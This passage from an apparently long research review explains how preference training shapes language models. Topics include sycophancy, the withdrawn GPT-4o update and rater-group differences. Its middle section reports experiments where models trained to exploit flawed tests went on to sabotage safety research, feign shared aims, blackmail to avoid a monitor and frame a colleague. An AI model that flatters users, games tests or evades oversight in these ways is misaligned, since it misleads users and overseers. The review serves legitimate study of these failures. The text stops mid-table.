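average of ln(P / (1 − P))

when the Bradley–Terry model holds. A majority for agreement in most pairs does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth. The average is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

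One experiment measured the gap in practice using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

Choosing the best answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the others. Over the full set of questions, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT version. A reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic overall even if it favours correction on most questions.

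### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

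A small change in the weight of a reward can have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above an agreeable one, and user ratings score the agreeable answer two points higher. If user ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the agreeable answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 changes this advantage from −0.1 to +0.2. With a beta of 0.1, if both answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy's share of agreeable answers rises from 27% to 88%. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's account gives no weights, but they show how one reward can suppress a behaviour until another reward outweighs it.

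OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal a fault that comes from rewarding what users like. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch.

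This is the most direct public evidence that user feedback can make a widely used chatbot sycophantic. But it is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update also included changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They studied SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. They gave every version three tests:

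- SycEval, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects
- a set of questions by Perez and colleagues, which measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinions
- ELEPHANT, which measures behaviour such as excessive validation and avoiding direct guidance when users ask for personal advice

The scores in the table are percentages, and a higher score means a more sycophantic model. Preference training used DPO for two of the models and a variant called APO for SmolLM3.

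| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
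| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This resembles the finding that SFT sets most of a model's political stances.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training. On the opinion test, a model that agrees and disagrees equally often scores 50%. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's sycophancy after SFT was 83% of its later level. Three of the four increases came from OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and its preference data.

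The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions came from RL on tasks with checkable answers, rather than from preference training. This RL was OLMo 3's final training stage, during which its agreement rose by 11.7 points.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They gave each final model pairs of answers that agreed or disagreed with a user, and calculated the average difference in its activations. They used this difference as a direction for sycophancy and measured how far each dataset's text moved the activations along it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, while in OLMo 3 the preference data scored higher. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

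This comparison is weaker evidence about preference training than about SFT, because preference training depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. The chosen answers had higher average sycophancy scores than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did favour sycophancy. The scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone, because the highest-scoring datasets often contained words such as "glad" and "fun". Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations barely changed how sycophantic its written answers were, which makes its scores less reliable.

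### Open datasets and user votes

The results from these open models may not apply to products trained on their users' votes. All three models are small, and their developers used fixed sets of preference pairs. None was trained the way OpenAI described, with ratings from a chatbot's own users as part of the RL reward.

Who judges the answers may also matter. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own message. If the message contains a misconception, the user probably believes it, while an independent rater is less likely to. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training makes models more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

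Some of the sycophancy in SFT data may come from preference training, because developers used other companies' leading models to write much of that data, and those models had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. In a preliminary check, they found that a dataset of human preferences from Reddit scored lower for sycophancy than either the SFT or the preference data, which is some evidence that people's votes don't always favour sycophancy.

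The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly answering different questions. Yang and colleagues show that a model can be highly sycophantic before its own preference training begins, while Shapira and colleagues show when a reward will increase any existing sycophancy. A direct test would train two copies of one SFT model on the same answer pairs, one with votes from the users who wrote the prompts and the other with votes from independent raters. If only the first copy became more sycophantic, the source of the votes would be the cause.

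### Exploiting a flawed test

Automatic tests don't reward flattery, since a program that checks code has no beliefs for a model to agree with. But a flawed test can let a model earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that learns to exploit a flaw may also start to misbehave in other situations, much as training on harmful advice can cause emergent misalignment.

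MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used RL to train models on coding tasks that had exploitable flaws. The models learned about the flaws either from their prompts or from synthetic documents added to their earlier training, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Models that learned to exploit the flaws then misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) also reported broad misalignment in models trained on demonstrations of reward hacking.

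Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public, so Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS and set up programming tasks with three known flaws. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt did not mention the flaws, but the model had trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them.

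The reward depended mainly on passing the tests and did not favour hostility or deceit. All four models learned to exploit the flaws under most settings in the version with prompts, but only the Olmo models did in the version with documents.

The researchers then looked for misalignment with six tests. In one, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it can use blackmail to block a new system that would monitor it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for selected runs. The runs with prompts are among the most misaligned of their kind.

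| Model | Source of knowledge about the flaws | Average of six tests | Open-ended questions | Blackmail to avoid monitoring | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0–4.3 | 2.0–2.1 | 1–2 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4 | 1.2 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1 | 1.3 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 10.0–12.8 | 2.5–3.5 | 4–10 | 39–65 |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 5.7–6.3 | 2.1–2.7 | 9–15 | 15–25 |

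Misbehaviour did occur, but unevenly across the tests. The run with the highest average in the table scored 12.8%, and almost 11 of those points came from the test about framing a colleague. Answers to open-ended questions were rarely misaligned. For comparison, SFT on insecure code raised the average for Olmo 32B by about four points.

The training itself explains part of the increase in misalignment. Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers removed the flaws and kept everything else the same, which makes its increase in the table less certain. Training on the documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before RL began. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their experiments consistently produced reward hacking but not wider misalignment.

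In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to exploit the incorrect tests, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. They repeated the training five times, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

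A model may also learn to exploit tests during SFT and carry that behaviour into RL. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that separately measures whether an answer passes the test and whether it is mathematically correct. Models learned to exploit the test when as little as 1% of the SFT examples did so, and the behaviour resurfaced during RL. RL then made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. This fits the covariance formula, in which even a rare behaviour can become more common if it earns a high reward.

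### Telling the model that the exploit is permitted

The spread may depend on what exploiting a test implies about the model. If the instructions forbid the exploit, using it is cheating, and training may strengthen a general tendency to break rules, whereas the same action is obedient if the instructions allow it. Inoculation prompting, the temporary training instruction that Bhalla and colleagues used against planted traits, relies on this difference.

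Jose and Stastny tested inoculation by telling Llama during RL that its only goal was to pass the tests and that exploiting them was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to exploit the tests' flaws, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to exploit them. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and colleagues also found inoculation to be the most reliable remedy they tried.

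Golechha and colleagues did not see a clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, and the runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of blackmail and of framing a colleague. This is weak evidence that inoculation fails, since they ran each instruction only once and the model was not very misaligned to begin with. The difference in model size may also matter.

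Permission seems to work only when the model receives it while learning to exploit the tests. Jose and Stastny also trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to exploit the tests, it was more misaligned than models that had received no permission. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without permission.

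The documents could still affect what else the model learned. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances, and models that learned to exploit the tests then adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can remove the existing one between reward hacking and bad behaviour. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of how training on that behaviour will change the model.

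Inoculation also works with SFT, including on toxic and sycophantic data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. When the training prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply, the model was less toxic when later tested without that request. Four of the five instructions they tried reduced harassment more than a safety instruction added only at test time. Tan and colleagues introduced the same technique in another 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and found that adding a single system prompt to the training data was enough to reduce unwanted side effects of SFT.

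A direct request can help, perhaps because it lowers the loss on the unwanted reply. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a toxic reply, the loss on that reply is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training has to change the model a lot. If a request for toxicity raises the chance to 90%, the loss is only about 0.1, and training changes the model little. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited more of the behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests.

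The wording of a training instruction can matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on math problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model always praised it. This taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

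Inoculation has other limits. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and inoculation can make it harder for the model to learn the behaviour that developers want. The paper's remedy is to include a small set of clean examples without the request, which show the model that it should normally behave well. In RL, giving a model permission to exploit a flaw can also lead it to do so sooner. Developers still have to fix the test if they want the model to solve the task.

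## Whether differences between rater groups reach the model

Preference data also depend on who judges the answers. If men and women, or liberals and conservatives, rate the same answers differently, models trained on their separate ratings might behave differently too. But the difference can shrink or disappear when researchers turn the ratings into training data, or when they train the model on that data.

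### Datasets that record who the raters are

Many preference datasets can't show whether rater groups differ. HH-RLHF contains the choices of 115 people, but according to Zhang and colleagues it does not record who made which choice. The public datasets DICES and PRISM link each rating to a person with a known background.

DICES contains safety judgements of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. As Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *DICES Dataset*, most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, which makes it hard to compare groups. In the smaller of the two DICES collections, 123 people in the US each judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 after removing low-quality work. Since everyone judged the same conversations, differences between groups cannot come from differences in the conversations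 they saw. However, each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 raters, so a few unusual people could noticeably move a group's average. Which group agreed most also depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability measure, and White raters agreed most by the share who gave the most popular answer.

PRISM covers far more people and topics, but with less control. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two "unguided" ones on any topic.

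Because PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, groups can differ in what they discussed as well as how they judged the models' responses. Women and non-binary people, for example, raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Model rankings also changed with participants' location. Mistral 7B rose seven places when the rankings used only participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven places when they used only participants in Asia. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so a change of a few places in one region is weak evidence that people there have different preferences.

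### How groups rated the same responses

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the most complete attempt to follow group differences from ratings to models, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The responses they rated all came from the same pool of 1,761, and all the prompts were related to gender.

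The researchers estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Their results are odds ratios, so where the paper says that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, the 18% means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into the share of the first group that would agree that a response has the quality if half of the second group did.

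| Groups | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |

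(The abstract gives 27.9% as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness, but that is the figure for sensitivity.)

People aged 51 to 60 found the responses less helpful than people under 31 did. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any dimension, and neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings.

Some of these differences are more certain than others. The analysis tested 70 effects and found seven that looked significant, but three or four would probably look significant by chance. A strict correction for the number of tests would require a p-value below about 0.0007. The gender difference in toxicity (p = 0.002) and both political differences (p = 0.006 and 0.010) are above that threshold.

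People also disagreed a great deal within each group. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. Members of the same group therefore disagreed 56% to 67% as much as they would have by chance. Knowing a rater's group helps fairly little in predicting how that person will rate a particular response.

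### Inconsistent raters as another explanation

Some apparent group differences might come from raters who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated nearly identical items more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%, although those prompts were less alike.

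In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Their harm ratings averaged 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than those of the more consistent half. Their inconsistency was therefore not purely random, which would mostly hide group differences by adding noise to both groups' ratings. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

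A group with more inconsistent members could therefore seem more tolerant of harm than it is. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another belong to the inconsistent half. A 13-point gap between the halves would then make the groups' averages differ by 2.6 points, even if consistent members of both groups thought alike.

The evidence so far does not favour this explanation. The PluriHarms raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in how consistently they rated, though the study could not exclude small effects. The same check is impossible for Ali and colleagues' participants because they rated each response only once.

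Differences in how groups understand the question are harder to rule out. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, supportive. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same written definitions, but people could still differ over what counts as considering a user's emotions.

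### What survives in the training data

DPO trains on preference pairs, so Ali and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs in which the chosen response had the higher rating on the dimension they wanted to improve. This conversion can remove a difference between groups. For example, if liberals rate two responses 2 and 4 for emotional awareness and conservatives rate them 3 and 5, both groups produce the same pair. The training data differs only if the groups rank the responses differently or disagree about which ones are equal.

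Differences between rater groups can also fail to reach the model because models' answers vary less than people's preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the answers in English matched only 41% of those preferences. Their training experiments in effect simulated a group whose members all want the same thing, since GPT-4o chose every preferred answer by a single value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers expressed that value better than the untuned models only about half of the time, which is close to chance. With more varied answers, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Even a group that agrees completely can therefore fail to influence a model if its members must choose between similar answers.

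The responses in Ali and colleagues' study were unusually varied. They came from a model without safety filters, which answered some prompts as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. Raters' gender and politics probably also matter more for questions about gender than for questions about cooking or travel. Group differences may therefore be smaller on ordinary prompts than in this study.

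### Models trained on one group's ratings

In their main experiment, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated each comparison with seven "uncensored" language models, which had few safeguards and ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Both sides of a comparison contributed the same number of ratings, so a larger group could not have more influence. This kept some training sets small, because the 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

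GPT-4o mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. The table gives the average differences across the seven models.

| Models compared | Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

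These differences of 3.5 to 5 points are smaller than the corresponding differences in the raters' ratings, which are 5 to 9 points on the scale used in the last column of the earlier table. The paper's headline figures for the raters, 18% to 44%, make the gap between raters and models look wider because they are odds.

The relative size of these differences also depends on how much training changed the model overall. DPO on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. DPO on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the differences linked to politics and ethnicity are more than half that size.

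The results for gender go in the intuitive direction, since women rated responses as more toxic than men did and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. The results for politics and race go the opposite way. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberal and White participants did, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Converting ratings into preference pairs removes most of the difference in average ratings between groups, so that difference need not predict how the models will differ. A group that rates most responses highly may also provide fewer clear contrasts to learn from.

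The choice of judge could also matter, because GPT-4o mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. If so, models trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings may have learned what those participants value and scored lower as a result. The researchers compared the judge's scores with two experts' scores on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this can't show whether the experts' standard matched each group's. Participants from both groups could settle the question by rating the answers of both sets of models.

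Using seven models makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks, but it does not show what would happen with other raters, because all seven learned from the same people. If one group happened to include a few participants with unusual tastes, every model would show the effect of those tastes. Training more models on random halves of the participants would show how much two models differ when the raters are not split by group.

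### Effects beyond the trained dimension

Ali and colleagues conclude that differences between rater groups affect the model only on the dimension that was rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Models trained on emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity, either between liberals and conservatives (p = 0.50) or between White and Black participants (p = 0.88).

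A non-significant result does not rule out a difference, and the paper's other results show that training on either toxicity or emotional awareness affects the other. DPO on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as DPO on emotional awareness ratings did. DPO on emotional awareness ratings also lowered toxicity by about 0.146.

Toxicity training raised emotional awareness by 0.28 points for every point it lowered toxicity. If the women's ratings simply trained the same behaviour more strongly than the men's, a toxicity difference of 0.035 between the groups would come with a difference in emotional awareness of about 0.01, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

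The results for politics and ethnicity are more informative. If liberal and conservative raters had taught their models more or less of the same thing, then by the same reasoning the difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness between those models would come with a toxicity difference of about 0.09. The researchers detected a toxicity difference of 0.035 between the women's and men's models, so they would probably have noticed one of 0.09. Liberal and conservative raters therefore seem to have taught the models somewhat different things.

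These findings cover only two dimensions. The researchers did not test whether a model trained on conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness gives more conservative answers about taxes or immigration. SFT on one-sided economics answers can cause this kind of spread across topics.

### Rating scales and disagreement

How researchers processed the ratings had larger effects than which group's ratings they used. Ali and colleagues trained models on several versions of the toxicity ratings from all participants. The table shows how much each version changed toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

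| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale. Finer ratings can separate responses that a two-point scale would treat as equal, but the two-point version also left out all neutral ratings, so it had less data. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the five original categories, and people who see only two options might use them differently.

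Keeping every rating worked 53% better than taking a majority vote, which Ali and colleagues interpret as evidence that disagreement is a useful signal. The amount of data may also explain the difference, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses and a majority vote leaves about a third as many labels. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the responses.

Averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response and erases the disagreement, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the benefit comes from using information from every rater rather than from preserving their disagreement. If three people rate a response 1, 4 and 5, the average of 3.3 reflects all three ratings. The researchers' majority-vote procedure would pick one of the three at random, because no rating has a majority. With about three raters per response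 and five options, such ties must have been common, which may be why majority voting did little better than using a single rater.

Lower toxicity also does not show that a model serves more groups well. Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives improves safety, but in this experiment they measured only the judge's toxicity scores. They did not test whether people who disagreed with the majority about a response preferred the model trained on their ratings.

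The last experiment compared DPO with GRPO, using ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO changed them by 0.020 and 0.029 in the same directions. GRPO trains on answers the model has just written, which no participant had rated. The paper bases the reward on a human rating, from 1.0 for "strongly disagree" that an answer is toxic to 0 for "strongly agree", but does not explain how new answers got ratings. GRPO's small effect may therefore come from poor rewards rather than the algorithm. The group differences above were found with DPO, and RL might pass on less of them.

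### Neutral conversations from four countries

Raters could also influence a model on subjects they never discussed. For example, a US rater's choices between restaurant recommendations might reflect American opinion more broadly. Two researchers tested this in a small exploratory experiment with PRISM. They took about 600 preference pairs per country from participants in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, using only unguided conversations, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs with DPO at a beta of 0.1.

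They compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. All four models were closer to public opinion in the US and the UK (about 0.74) than in Chile and Mexico (0.70 to 0.72). No model matched its own raters' country reliably better than the other countries. The model trained on British ratings even matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the model trained on Chilean ratings did.

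The researchers also looked for differences in style between the US and UK models, using 290 answers to neutral prompts. Three of 22 features differed reliably, all by small amounts: the US model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. Testing 22 features would be likely to produce about one such difference by chance. A classifier that used all the features identified the right model 52.7% of the time (±9.6 points), which is not reliably better than guessing.

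This is not strong evidence that such transfer never happens, because the model was tiny by current standards and the training sets were small. In addition, Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's answers vary too little for a model to learn even a value that every simulated rater shares. Cultural values probably have even less chance to affect a choice in unguided conversations.

With more data, labels can pass on an unrelated preference. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that both SFT and DPO transferred preferences for particular animals this way. The DPO models trained on up to 30,000 examples, 50 times as many as each country's model. A second round of training strengthened the effect with SFT but weakened it with DPO. However, a preference for cats or lions is much simpler than a country's public opinion, and human raters from one country do not all share the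 same views.

### Changing the mix of raters

Developers rarely train a model on one group alone, so a more practical question is whether the make-up of a mixed pool matters. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew 145 of PRISM's raters by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do to choose their members, so that the panel approximately matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then used DPO to train Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on the panel's judgements, and compared them with models trained on the whole pool.

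The researchers evaluated the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that a representative group of Americans had helped to write. Models trained on the panel's ratings ranked above those trained on the whole pool's under all six ranking methods, and the advantage grew with model size. Keeping all the raters but giving more weight to those more likely to be selected also helped, though less.

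Who is in the pool therefore seems to affect a model's behaviour, even when the groups overlap heavily. But the researchers trained on only one panel drawn by lottery, and another 145 people might have given a different result. Choosing different PRISM raters also changes the prompts, because participants wrote their own. The improvement could therefore come partly from what the panel's members talked about and partly from how they judged the answers.

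Kirk and colleagues studied, without training a model, who benefits when a panel chooses one for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from PRISM's US participants and selected the model each panel rated highest. Panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the US sample less well than those picked by mixed panels. Panels of 100 White participants did better than mixed panels for the sample as a whole, but worse for people who were not White. Even the most popular model received the highest rating only 45% of the time when participants compared it with up to three others.

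## Pooling raters when one view outnumbers another

When a developer trains one reward model on everyone's votes, the result depends on how many raters hold each view as well as on the views themselves. Suppose 70% of raters belong to group A, whose members choose answer X over answer Y 90% of the time. The other 30% belong to group B, whose members choose X 20% of the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the share of votes for X is

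0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives X a reward gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80, over Y. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 favours X by about 3,000 to 1. Members of group B would choose Y four times out of five, but the policy almost never produces it.

A developer could instead estimate each group's own reward gap and average the two, weighted by group size. Group A's gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and group B's is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so the weighted average is 1.12. The table compares the two calculations for different sizes of group A.

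| Group A's share | Pooled vote for X | Gap from pooled votes | Average of the groups' gaps | Policy's chance of X (pooled votes, beta 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 | −0.31 | 3% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | +0.05 | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | +0.41 | 88% |
| 70% | 69% | +0.80 | +1.12 | 99.97% |

With pooled votes, the policy switches to Y when group A falls below about 43% of raters. With averaged gaps, the threshold is about 39%. Between these thresholds, the two methods lead to different answers.

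They differ because a vote share can't exceed 100%, however strong the preference. If group A chose X 99% of the time instead of 90%, its gap would more than double, from 2.20 to 4.60, but the pooled vote would rise only from 69% to 75%. Pooling votes therefore gives little extra weight to very strong preferences.

The groups in this example disagree far more than most real ones. In the study by Ali and colleagues, demographic groups differed by only 5 to 9 points, and members of the same group often disagreed. Pooling matters most on questions where groups want opposite things.

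### When there are more than two answers

When there are three or more answers, a reward model can score one highest even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against all the others. The proof assumes that there are unlimited votes, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

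Suppose 60 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, so it wins 70% on average. The best-fitting reward model scores Y about 0.3 points above X, and at a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy favours Y over X by about 21 to 1. Without Z, which nobody ranked first, the policy would favour X over Y by 58 to 1.

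As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, the Borda count can thus reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head. This isn't always bad, since everyone in the example ranks Y first or second, while 40 raters put X last. But the result depends on which other answers are in the dataset, and raters can exploit that. If the 60 supporters of X falsely ranked Z above Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

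The answer with the highest Borda count can also differ from the one that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users vote against seeing information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. If the information is worth 20 points to each of the 20% who need it and inconveniences everyone else by one point, its average benefit is 3.2 points, but users vote against it 80 to 20.

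Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone. A standard reward model recovers it if raters' individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Information about Pell Grants breaks this condition, because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other information.

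### Opposed groups and a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a limit on how well a policy trained with one reward can serve a particular group. They compare it with the policy that would be best for that group, scoring both by the group's own reward and subtracting the KL penalty. The shortfall is at least

C · ε · (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of raters, C depends on the model's features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.7 in the opening example. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that is a weighted sum of features of limited size.

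Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it only sets a lower bound on the shortfall. Group size affects that bound modestly, with a drop from 50% of raters to 10% raising it by a factor of 1.8.

Their experiment shows a larger effect. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' data, and tested it on each group separately. The last column of the table gives the calculated result a developer would see on test data with the same mixture as the training data.

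| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on the same mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
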